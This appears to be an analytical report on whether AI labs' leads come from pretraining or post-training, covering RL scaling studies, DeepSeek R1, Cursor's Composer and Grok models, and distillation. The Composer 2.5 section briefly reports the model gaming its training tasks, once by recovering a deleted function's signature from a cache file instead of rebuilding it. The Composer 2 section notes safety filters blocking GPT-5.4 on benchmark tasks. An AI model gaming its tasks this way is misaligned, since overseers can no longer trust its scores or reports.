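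Training on separate skills is less effective. *OMEGA* (2025) used RL to train models on individual mathematical skills, often to more than 69% accuracy, and found that the models usually failed on problems that needed two of those skills together. On problems that needed a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, but that training on individual skills might not be enough for combined tasks.

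*Select and Improve* (2026) disputes part of Yuan and colleagues' result. In its experiments, models that had seen two-part problems during SFT could learn three- to five-part problems through RL, but models that had learned only the individual parts didn't improve. The disagreement could come from small differences in what the models could do before RL.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes two measurements to explain such differences: whether the base model ever produces a complete correct solution within a realistic number of attempts, and whether it can carry out each necessary step on its own. When a model can do both, RL makes correct solutions more frequent. When it can do the steps but never solves the whole problem, RL may have nothing to reward. If it can't do the steps either, it probably needs more supervised training first.

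Qu tested this on strings of five digits. One operation moved the first digit to the end, and another added three to the first digit. Small language models first learned the operations separately, and some then saw 100 or 300 examples that combined them. Every model received the same RL. The table shows results for problems held out from training, averaged over three RL runs.

| Model and training before RL | pass@1, before and after RL | pass@64, before and after RL |
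|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, separate operations only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B, separate operations only | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 50.0% |

All of these models performed the two operations almost perfectly in isolation. But the model in the first Qwen row never produced a complete solution that RL could reward. With a hundred examples it did, and RL then raised both pass@1 and pass@64. When the model was already good, RL mostly improved pass@1, as Yue and colleagues would expect.

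Gemma only seems to be an exception. Qu checked its training problems and found that, before RL, the model had solved six of the 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts. These few successes were apparently enough for RL to start working, so a pass@64 of zero on a test set doesn't prove that RL will fail.

This explains the conflicting results better than either side's general claim, although the experiment is tiny and artificial. Most of the predictive power also comes from the first measurement, the rate of complete solutions. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't yet show that a model's knowledge of the separate steps helps predict the result of RL once that rate is known. In two of the three model families, models that knew both operations gained nothing from RL.

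Meta's work on a small model for phones suggests the same thing. In *MobileLLM-R2*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2026) tracked the difference between pass@16 and pass@1 while they pretrained a 2.5-billion-parameter model. A large difference means the model can solve many problems, but not reliably. When that difference stopped growing late in pretraining, further pretraining also added little to the score after post-training. Their post-training used SFT and distillation rather than RL, so the dependence on the base model may extend beyond RL.

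The hundred examples in Qu's experiment make it harder to divide the lead between pretraining and post-training. Using them required almost no compute, yet they changed the result of RL from nothing to 45%. A developer could add similar examples during continued pretraining, and the resulting advantage would look like a better base model. But it would come from a choice of data, which a rival could copy without building a larger data centre.

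### The speed and the ceiling of RL

The chess study used a single RL method throughout. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, did the reverse, comparing many methods on mostly the same 8-billion-parameter model. The work took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). They described each run with an S-shaped curve:

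R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the score before RL and A is the ceiling the score approaches with unlimited RL compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B controls how steeply the score rises around that point. If B is 2, for example, the model has made 6% of the possible gain at a quarter of C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid.

A rival can make up for a slower method by buying more compute, but not for a lower ceiling. Khatri and colleagues found that several popular choices mainly affect speed, including how to average the errors across answers, how to rescale the rewards, and whether to keep generating new attempts while the model updates. Choices that changed the ceiling included the loss function (the formula that turns rewards into updates), the number of problems per update, the permitted length of the reasoning, and the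 size of the model. Longer reasoning slowed progress at first but led to a higher final score, so part of that gain comes from inference compute.

The largest single effect came from calculating the model's last layer with more precise numbers, which raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. During RL, one copy of the model generates answers while another learns from them, and small rounding differences make the two copies assign different probabilities to the same token. A post-training advantage like this could be large, but it is easy to copy because a paper can describe it in one sentence.

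Whether a choice affects speed or the ceiling can depend on the other choices, however. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and then reversed them one at a time. Most versions reached about the same ceiling, and even using more precise numbers made little difference on the 8-billion-parameter model. Gundlach and colleagues found similar interactions among the pretraining techniques they tested.

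The better base model still had a large advantage. Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 17 billion parameters for each token, was trained with ScaleRL and passed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with one-sixth of the RL compute. Its performance ceiling was also much higher. The two models differ in more than size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale, but it agrees with the chess results.

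Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, then extended the run to 100,000 to test the curve's predictions. The final score closely matched the forecast. They predicted scores on problems similar to those in training and paid less attention to whether the gains carried over to other tasks.

More recent work has questioned whether the S-shape is useful in practice. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), scores usually level off only long after most developers would have stopped training. Several 2026 papers, including one from Meta AI and the chess study, therefore use a straight line in which each tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same number of points. Both formulas fitted the observed runs well. Their forecasts for mathematics were reliable up to about twice the compute used for fitting, but those for programming and planning were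 less reliable. A twofold increase is small by industry standards, since OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. The straight line also has no ceiling, so it can't be used to estimate when better RL stops compensating for a weaker base model.

### The elicitation account

*Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, by the researcher Nathan Lambert in Interconnects, explains rapid gains on similar base models in general terms as post-training extracting and strengthening useful behaviour already present in the base. Lambert compares it to Formula 1, where teams begin the season with a new chassis and engine, then spend the year improving aerodynamics and other systems. The best teams gain more during a season than they do by changing chassis.

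Lambert's own example is OLMoE, an open model whose average score rose from 35 to 48 between two versions while most of its pretraining stayed the same. Lambert also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that most of the improvement in Claude 3.6 and 3.7 came from post-training. But Lambert counts the last part of pretraining, on carefully chosen data, as post-training, so some of the credit would go to continued pretraining under the definitions used here.

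Lambert considers the efficiency of RL the best evidence for elicitation. Developers once used up to 14 million worked examples to teach mathematics, whereas RL on a few thousand problems gives better results. It would be surprising if so few problems could supply the whole ability. An earlier paper, *LIMA*, had suggested that a model learns almost everything in pretraining and then learns a style of answering from a small set of examples. Lambert rejects this view of post-training as superficial, because RL on mathematics problems also improves much harder kinds of reasoning.

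The experiments support the account's main prediction, made in Interconnects, that larger and better base models speed up post-training progress. Shen and colleagues measured that effect, and Yue and colleagues' results also fit. The account is harder to apply when the complete solution was absent, or too rare to observe, before RL. One can still call the combination latent because the parts were there, but then almost any success would count as elicitation. Lambert concedes that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new. Qu's first measurement, how often the base model succeeds before RL starts, makes the idea more testable.

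The account also doesn't predict which lab should lead. If post-training draws on what the base model contains, a lab needs a strong base, but two labs with equally good bases could still differ greatly in how much they extract. Yue and colleagues found that six RL algorithms all left pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. A lab that closed half that gap would raise pass@1 by more than 20 points without any new pretraining.

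### The distance to frontier training

The largest pretraining budget in the chess study was 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and Kimi K2's pretraining took about 46,000 times as much. Even within the study, when Shen and colleagues fitted their formula without the largest models, which had 680 million parameters, and then predicted those models' scores, the typical error was 4.8 points, about three times the error for the smaller sizes. The study is therefore much better evidence for the direction of the effect in frontier models than for the size of the effect.

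Chess also differs from language in ways that affect the best split of compute. Pretraining loss fell much faster with additional data in chess than in earlier studies of language, and a chess model needs no general knowledge. The rough estimate of RL's share of compute for DeepSeek-R1 was 15%, below the 20–32% that was best for the chess models trained with more compute. This gap doesn't show that DeepSeek should have doubled its RL, since equal amounts of compute can take very different lengths of time in the two stages, and a company also has to find enough tasks suitable for RL.

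The RL in most of these experiments is also narrower than current practice. It rewards one checkable answer, whereas frontier developers also train agents that use tools over many steps and are scored less exactly. Yue and colleagues studied models from early 2025 that had trained on small public datasets, and thought that longer training or interaction with an environment might change the result. Some evidence supports this. ProRL ran RL on a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours and reported solutions beyond the base model's reach, and Cursor reported that best-of-k scores rose during RL for the much larger Composer 2.

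The experiments also don't reproduce the comparison between rival labs, which differ in the quality of both their pretraining and their RL. Shen and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining and RL but kept the methods the same, while Khatri and colleagues varied the RL methods on very few base models.

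## The same base model with different post-training

Open weights allow a version of this test on models close to frontier size. A company takes a model that someone else has pretrained, trains it further in its own way, and compares the result with the original and with a leading closed model. Both versions share the same original pretraining, so that can't explain the difference between them. The simplest summary is the share of the gap that closed:

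share closed = (new score − old score) / (frontier score − old score)

The design estimates how much of the gap a follower can close by changing the post-training on its own base model, which was 25% in the invented example of two labs. It doesn't estimate how much of its lead the leader would lose without its post-training recipe, which was 67% in that example. The follower's new post-training may also be worse than the leader's overall, or better on the one kind of task the follower cares about.

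### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

The best-known case is DeepSeek's R1, published in January 2025. DeepSeek had released V3, an ordinary chat model, the month before, and it made R1 from the same base by adding RL for reasoning. Its first experiment, R1-Zero, used no worked examples and rewarded only correct answers in the right format. This raised its score on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, from 15.6% to 71.0%. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, so for R1 DeepSeek started with a few thousand readable solutions before running RL. It then used the improved model to write most of a set of 800,000 examples, retrained the base on them, and finished with another round of RL.

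DeepSeek's own scores compare R1 with V3 and with OpenAI's o1, the leading reasoning model of the time.

| Test | V3 | R1 | o1 | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 | 102% |
| LiveCodeBench (short programming problems) | 36.2 | 65.9 | 63.4 | 109% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 | 104% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 | 75% |
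| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 | 24% |

R1 caught up with o1 in mathematics and programming but closed only about a quarter of the gap on SimpleQA, which tests obscure facts. RL is a poor way to teach facts that the base model never learned, so o1's remaining advantage on SimpleQA probably came from its pretraining.

DeepSeek had already post-trained V3 with SFT and RL, using answers from an internal R1 model, so comparing R1 with V3 understates R1's gain. On the other hand, R1 writes thousands of tokens before it answers, so some of the gain comes from thinking time. A May 2025 update to R1, still on the same base, raised its score on the 2025 AIME from 70% to 87.5%, while its average reasoning grew from 12,000 to 23,000 tokens per question.

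The RL was cheap compared with pretraining. In the version of its paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek put the cost at $294,000. That covers 147,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips at $2 an hour, but leaves out staff, earlier experiments and V3 itself. Those hours are about 5% of the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported for V3, though Epoch's FLOP estimates imply a larger share.

### How Cursor trained Composer 2

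Composer 2, a coding model from Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, is a better guide to what an outsider can do with open weights, because Cursor did not pretrain its own base model as DeepSeek did. After the model's launch in March 2026, reports emerged that it was built on Kimi K2.5. Moonshot, K2.5's developer, confirmed this in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), and said that Cursor used K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership.

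The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes the training process. Cursor first compared K2.5 with two other Chinese open models, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5. It tested their knowledge of software libraries, their ability to keep track of a file through many edits, and how well they predicted Cursor's private code. DeepSeek V3.2 did best on the last two tests, but K2.5 scored 83.2% on knowledge to DeepSeek's 68.9%. Cursor chose K2.5, citing its general strength and its efficiency on Cursor's systems. It deliberately ignored tests of the models as coding agents, because RL can change those abilities drastically. GLM-5 was the better agent at that point, scoring 42.7% on Cursor's benchmark to K2.5's 36.0%.

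Cursor then continued pretraining the model on a large body of text that was mostly code. It used most of the compute for this stage on passages of 32,000 tokens, then extended the length to 256,000, and ended with a short round of SFT on coding tasks. The model's prediction error on Cursor's code fell linearly with the logarithm of compute.

For RL, the model attempted each task several times in virtual machines that imitated real Cursor sessions, with the same tools that customers' agents use. Cursor rewarded correct, concise and conventional code, and training favoured attempts that did better than the others at the same task. Cursor used each task only once and increased the share of hard tasks during the run. When a task exceeded the amount of text the model could handle at once, the model wrote a summary and continued from it. The final reward also applied to these summaries, so the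 model learned to keep the important details in them.

Much of the recipe is engineering that a rival would have to discover or read about. In a mixture-of-experts model, the rounding differences that Khatri and colleagues studied can send the same token to different experts in the two copies. Cursor therefore recorded which experts the first copy chose and had the second reuse nearly all of those choices. Cursor also found that a faster, approximate form of division made training collapse after about a hundred steps in one number format but caused no trouble in another.

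### How much of the gap closed

The report gives scores for K2.5, Composer 2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had the highest score on all three benchmarks. The first three rows below use results from Cursor's harness. The last two rows replace some of those results with scores that the other developers reported for their own models.

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | GPT-5.4 | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
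| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 | 63.9 | 91% |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 | 66.5 | 75% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 | 76.8 | 74% |
| Terminal-Bench, self-reported K2.5 and GPT-5.4 | 50.8 | 61.7 | 75.1 | 45% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, self-reported K2.5 | 73.0 | 73.7 | 76.8 | 18% |

K2.5 as Moonshot released it had already been through Moonshot's post-training, so the table compares two companies' training on largely the same pretraining.

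On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of real bug reports from public software projects, Composer 2 scored only 0.7 points above Moonshot's figure for K2.5. Most of the larger gain in Cursor's test may only make up for points K2.5 lost because the harness was unfamiliar, since Cursor trained Composer 2 in that harness. The result on Terminal-Bench, which tests tasks carried out by typing commands, is more robust. But OpenAI's safety filters blocked GPT-5.4 on five of the 89 tasks, and Cursor scored those as failures. If GPT-5.4 had done as well on those five as on the others, it would have scored about 70, and Composer 2 would have closed 62% of the gap instead of 75%.

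The 91% figure comes from CursorBench, which Cursor built from its engineers' real sessions. It did so because public tests leak into training data, and their tasks are small and unusually well specified. The median CursorBench task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 on the common SWE-bench tests, and has a much shorter description. But Cursor chose the tasks, trained the model on similar ones and ran the test. Epoch AI also publishes CursorBench results, but takes them from Cursor's leaderboard, so they aren't an independent check.

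All three benchmarks also test only coding. Cursor specialised the model entirely in coding, while GPT-5.4 has to be good at much else. The ECI and similar indexes also cover mathematics, science and general knowledge, and Composer 2's scores are no evidence that Cursor narrowed the gaps in those areas. GPT-5.4 scored 92.5% on Cursor's knowledge test, about nine points above K2.5, which suggests that a knowledge gap existed even within software before Cursor's training began.

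### What the gain includes

This report counts continued pretraining as pretraining, so these shares are too high for post-training alone. Cursor hasn't published a version of Composer 2 without that stage, but it ran a smaller experiment on Qwen3-Coder, an open model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. It gave three copies a small, medium or large amount of continued pretraining, then put each through the same SFT and RL. The copies that predicted code better also earned higher rewards after a fixed number of RL steps. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in chess, though Cursor had only three data points and measured reward in training rather than a benchmark score.

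According to Cursor, Composer 1.5 used over 20 times as much RL as Composer 1. It scored 44.2 on CursorBench, compared with 38.0 for Composer 1. Composer 2 gained another 17.1 points, with a newer base, continued pretraining and its own RL run. Nobody outside Cursor can tell how much each of these contributed, but it would be surprising if the base and the continued pretraining contributed little.

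The RL results also bear on whether RL adds abilities. During Composer 2's RL, the best-of-k score on held-out problems, including CursorBench tasks, rose along with the average, unlike in Yue and colleagues' experiments. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush took this as a sign that the model was learning new solution paths.

That reading is possible, but the evidence is weak without results at large k, where any lost abilities would show. Cursor also measured the change from the start of RL, after it had trained the model on a lot of code. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the pattern in smaller models trained on math carries over to large agents.

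### Composer 2.5 and its training compute

In May 2026, Cursor released Composer 2.5, the successor to Composer 2, again built on Kimi K2.5. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company trained it on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one kind of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it so that the original tests pass. The model sometimes found a way around the work, in one case by recovering a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file.

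Cursor also changed how the model learns from single mistakes. An attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and one bad step barely affects the final reward. Cursor therefore inserted a hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the point of the mistake and looked at how it changed the model's probabilities for its next tokens. It then trained the model to get closer to those probabilities without the hint.

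The scores rose again:

| Benchmark | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 61.7 | 69.3 | 69.4 | 82.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.7 | 79.8 | 80.5 | 77.8 |
| CursorBench 3.1, highest effort listed | 52.2 | 63.2 | 64.8 | 64.3 |

These figures come from Cursor's *Composer*, a product page that uses rivals' self-reported scores for the two public tests. On Terminal-Bench, Cursor's models improved but did not gain on the frontier. OpenAI's self-reported score rose from 75.1 with GPT-5.4 to 82.7 with GPT-5.5, and Cursor's newest model at the time was 13.4 points behind in both cases.

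Composer 2.5 also scored 63 on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents, behind Opus 4.7 at 67 and GPT-5.5 at 65, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* in the newsletter The Batch. Each model ran in its own company's harness. This outside test is better evidence than CursorBench that Cursor had come close to the frontier in coding.

It had spent heavily to get there. Cursor attributes 85% of Composer 2.5's total compute to its own training and RL. Zhijian Jun, in *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5*, gives the rest as 7.5% for Kimi K2 and 7.5% for the extension to K2.5. Those shares allow a rough estimate in FLOP, starting from the 3.0 × 10²⁴ for K2's pretraining:

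- Composer 2.5 in total: 3.0 × 10²⁴ / 0.075 ≈ 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- Cursor's part: 0.85 × 4.0 × 10²⁵ ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The estimate assumes that the percentages refer to FLOP, not chip-hours or money, and that the K2 share covers little besides its pretraining. The K2 figure also comes from a rule that ignores the extra compute needed to process very long texts. Epoch's separate estimate for K2.5 is 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for K2 and its extension together. If that is 15% of the total, the total is 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which agrees well with the estimate here. elie (2026), in *cursor is at frontier scale, both in terms of performance and compute*, compared the budget to pretraining a model with 200 billion active parameters on about 56 trillion tokens. By the same rule, that would take 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 1.7 times as much.

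Even the lower figure is more than half of Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5, and Cursor's part alone is 11 times the compute used to pretrain K2. DeepSeek's RL used a small fraction of the compute that went into its base model, while Cursor used almost six times as much as Moonshot had used on the base model Cursor started from. Composer 2.5 is a poor example of a low-compute recipe making up for scale, because Cursor added large-scale training after Moonshot's pretraining. An unknown part of the 85% went to continued pretraining, so that figure doesn't measure post-training's share.

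Composer 2.5 fell slightly further behind two other models when Cursor's benchmark got harder. On CursorBench 3.2, Cursor listed it at 56.1%, close to GPT-5.6 Luna (56.8%) and Claude Sonnet 5 (56.9%) at their high-effort settings. Version 4.0 added longer tasks, and Composer 2.5 scored 27.7%, against 29.4% and 30.8% for the same two models. The extra loss is small, but one would expect it if some of the earlier gain had come from fitting a particular kind of task.

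### Other companies on open bases

Many developers now build on someone else's model, though few have had a budget as large as Cursor's. Hsiao reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026) that prominent American developers now base products on Chinese open models.

Prime Intellect, an American start-up, released INTELLECT-3 in November 2025. The company started from the base model of GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model with 106 billion parameters, and applied its own SFT and RL. By the company's own figures, INTELLECT-3 scored 88.0% on the 2025 AIME, against 82.0% for the Chinese developer's own post-trained version. On graduate-level science the two were nearly equal, at 74.4% and 73.3%. Prime Intellect used 512 Nvidia H200 chips for about two months. Even at full speed throughout, the chips could have performed only about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a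 tenth of the estimate for Cursor's training. A modest amount of compute was enough to improve on another company's post-training, at least in mathematics, but INTELLECT-3 didn't come near the frontier in general.

Moonshot has also kept developing the K2 line. Its Kimi K2.7 Code scored 49.7% on CursorBench 3.2, about six points below Composer 2.5, and generated more than twice as many tokens per task. The comparison favours Cursor, which had trained Composer 2.5 for that harness, but it suggests that having a good base model doesn't guarantee skill at post-training.

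### From Kimi K2.5 to pretraining from scratch

Cursor later moved away from open bases. When it announced a partnership with SpaceX in spring 2026, it wrote that it had wanted to push its training much further but had been "bottlenecked by compute". In announcing Composer 2.5, it said it was training a "significantly larger model from scratch" with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division, using ten times as much total compute. If the comparison is with Composer 2.5's total, that means about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. tbreak (2026) reported that SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the editor became Grok Build on 30 November but kept its agent harness.

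Cursor's decision to move to a larger base model is some evidence that post-training has limits. The company had already come close to the frontier in coding with a base that anyone could download, and it had a strong commercial reason to avoid the cost of pretraining if more RL would be enough. Other motives probably mattered too, such as independence from a Chinese supplier and SpaceX's interest in using its own data centre.

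The first joint model was Grok 4.5, released in July 2026. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes it as a mixture-of-experts model in a different size class from Composer 2.5, trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data and with a broader mix of subjects. It is probably the model Cursor promised in May, or a close relative, but the announcement gives no compute figure and doesn't mention the earlier plan. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, as calling it "an Opus-class model", a comparison with Anthropic's former top line.

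Grok 4.5 performed well but did not take the lead. *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) reports that it scored 83.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, one point behind Claude Fable 5. It came fourth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and on DeepSWE, another software engineering test, it scored 53% to Fable 5's 70%. Its 66.7% on CursorBench 3.2, ten points above Composer 2.5, is unreliable because an old copy of Cursor's code had accidentally entered Grok 4.5's training data.

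Cursor's *Grok 4.7* reports that SpaceXAI and Cursor again moved to a new, larger base than Grok 4.6's and did a longer RL run on tasks that take many hours. Cursor's CursorBench 4.0 leaderboard also lists how much each model wrote, which helps to separate the effect of longer work from the effects of other changes.

| Model and effort setting | Score | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | 27.7% | 17,347 |
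| Grok 4.6, low | 33.4% | 16,307 |
| Grok 4.7, low | 33.1% | 15,677 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 43.7% | 15,811 |
| Grok 4.6, extra high | 41.4% | 49,814 |
| Grok 4.7, extra high | 46.3% | 70,141 |

At about 16,000 tokens, the two Grok models beat Composer 2.5 by five to six points. They have newer post-training as well as different bases, so the larger base may account for only part of that lead. Despite its larger base, Grok 4.7 was no better than Grok 4.6 at this length and did better only when it worked for longer. Scale may have helped more on other tests. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which consists of multi-hour tasks, Grok 4.6 scored 20.3% and Grok 4.7 scored 37.6%, though Grok 4.7 ran at a higher effort setting.

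Claude Opus 5.5 scored more than ten points higher than Grok 4.7 while using almost the same number of tokens, so longer answers can't explain its lead on this test. By then, Cursor and SpaceXAI had their own base model, access to one of the world's largest data centres, and a post-training team that had nearly matched the frontier using another developer's base model. They were still behind at the start of December, when Cursor listed Grok 4.7 at 48.6% on CursorBench 4.1, Claude Fable 5.2 at 61.3% and Gemini 4 Neon at 65.4%.

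## What distillation transfers, and how much Chinese labs owe to it

Cursor started from another company's weights. A developer that can't get a rival's weights can still train its own model on the answers the rival's model gives. This is called distillation, and the model that supplies the answers is the teacher, while the one trained on them is the student. Distillation is probably the cheapest way for a post-training lead to spread, because the follower doesn't need the teacher's training recipe or the data centre used to train it. American companies accuse Chinese ones of large-scale distillation, and researchers disagree about how much it has helped.

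### Training on probabilities and training on text

In the form that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student learns from the teacher's full probabilities. At each position in a text, the teacher assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the same values. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, write the error at each position as

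loss = −Σ p(v) × log q(v)

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Ordinary next-token training uses the same formula, but p is 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for everything else. Suppose a text begins "The capital of Australia is". A web page supplies one continuation, Canberra. A teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 6% and Melbourne 2%, so the student also learns which mistakes are plausible.

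Companies that sell access to closed models give customers only text, without the full probabilities behind it, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Customers can train a student to predict this text, as in any other SFT. Lambert, who writes Interconnects, thinks "synthetic data" would be a better name for this practice than "distillation". A company can therefore distil from full probabilities only if it has the teacher's weights, either because it trained the model or because the weights are open.

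*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists four uses for a teacher model's text: generating new training data, supplying step-by-step reasoning, cleaning existing data, and grading a student's attempts during RL. The student never imitates the teacher's words in cleaning and grading, so these uses may be hard to detect in the finished model. Developers train on a teacher's full output probabilities, rather than its text, mainly within their own model families. Google pretrained some of its small Gemma models this way.

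### Combining several teachers

Full probabilities have recently gained a second use, at the end of post-training. A lab may want one model that is good at mathematics, software and following instructions, but RL on one of these can damage the others. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe a solution that the Chinese company Xiaomi used for its model MiMo-V2-Flash:

1. The lab trains a base model with SFT on a broad set of examples.
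2. It makes several copies and trains each with RL in one subject, which produces a set of specialists.
3. It returns to the SFT model and uses it as the student. The student attempts a task, and the specialist in that subject rates every token the student wrote.

The rating for a token is

log p(teacher) − log p(student)

If the student generated a token it had given a 10% probability and the specialist gives that token 50%, the rating is log 5, or about +1.6, and training makes the token more likely. If the specialist gives it 1%, the rating is about −2.3. These ratings carry much more information than the single score that ordinary RL assigns to a whole attempt.

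In on-policy distillation, the student trains on its own text. A student that only imitates a teacher's text rarely sees examples of what to do after its own mistakes, and on-policy training covers those situations.

Ma and colleagues compared the method with several alternatives on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. The last column is the average across all three subjects, including two tests not shown in the table.

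| Training after the shared SFT | AIME 2025 | IFBench (instructions) | SWE-bench Verified | Gap to specialists closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 42.7 | 35.8 | 0% |
| Separate RL specialist for each subject | 54.8 | 78.4 | 51.2 | 100% |
| One RL run on all subjects | 52.7 | 75.0 | 48.8 | 88% |
| SFT on the specialists' text | 51.6 | 81.0 | 45.8 | 82% |
| On-policy distillation | 51.5 | 77.9 | 50.4 | 94% |

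The mixed RL run had no teacher, so comparing it with the other methods in the table shows what a teacher adds. Imitating the specialists' text did slightly worse overall than mixed RL. It did well at following instructions but closed only 65% of the gap in software engineering, where tasks take many steps. The student did better than with either alternative when it had access to the specialists' probabilities. It also needed only about 25,000 to 30,000 samples in two of the subjects, compared with 150,000 to 180,000 for mixed RL, though that doesn't count training the specialists.

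The on-policy method's advantage may depend on tuning. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which well-tuned distillation on fixed data matched the on-policy method, and merging the specialists' weights recovered most of the gains. Ma and colleagues found that simply averaging the weights closed only 33% of the gap, while a more careful merging method closed 86%.

Several companies now use the method. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) lists DeepSeek and Nvidia among them, and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a version for a model with 250 billion parameters. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) adds an ordinary RL reward to the teacher's rating, so the student can earn more reward by departing from the teacher when that leads to more right answers. On the 2025 AIME, the student rose from 89.3% to 94.1%, just above its specialist's 93.9%.

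This kind of distillation is a poor way to copy a closed rival's model because it needs the teacher's probabilities for text the student has just written. Ma and colleagues also found that it works stably when teacher and student come from the same SFT model. So when a Chinese lab reports distilling from several teachers, they are usually its own models. The skills transferred came from the lab's own RL, though the earlier SFT may have included text from outside the lab.

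### From R1 to Qwen

The best-known test of distillation from text is DeepSeek's own. In January 2025, DeepSeek took the 800,000 examples it had assembled while training R1 and used them for SFT on smaller models, including several from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The students received no RL. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists the results:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
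|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The loss depends strongly on the test. The smallest student kept 86% of R1's score on MATH, a set of competition problems that are mostly easier than AIME's. On GPQA, the graduate-level science test, it scored 33.8%, but guessing would score 25% because each question has four options. The student kept about a fifth of R1's margin over guessing. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model that stores far more than 37 billion parameters, so the largest student is smaller relative to its teacher than it appears in the table.

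Epoch estimated that raising Qwen's scores by the same amount through pretraining would have taken several times more compute for GPQA and several orders of magnitude more for MATH. That large a gap is a reason to distrust both figures as measures of general capability. MATH scores were also close to the ceiling, which inflates any compute-equivalent gain. R1's examples taught the student models to reason at length, so part of the improvement came from inference compute.

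Epoch also made two less direct comparisons to get a broader estimate. Olmo 3, a fully open American model whose recipe included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Epoch treats this sixfold reduction as an upper limit on distillation's effect, since the recipe included other improvements. OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Epoch tentatively concluded from this that distillation could reduce compute several-fold across a wide range of tasks. It also noted that the mini models often do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual recall, which is consistent with R1's weakness on obscure facts.

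### Students without a stronger teacher

None of those comparisons shows what a student would have gained from similar training without the teacher. In one test of this, reported in its R1 paper, DeepSeek ran large-scale RL directly on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model, with no examples from R1. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME, 91.6% on MATH and 55.0% on GPQA. The distilled student of the same size scored 26 points higher on AIME, but only 3 points higher on MATH and 7 on GPQA. RL alone could therefore produce much of the gain on MATH and GPQA that might be credited to the teacher. On AIME, the harder mathematics test, the teacher made a large difference, and the student didn't need a long RL run.

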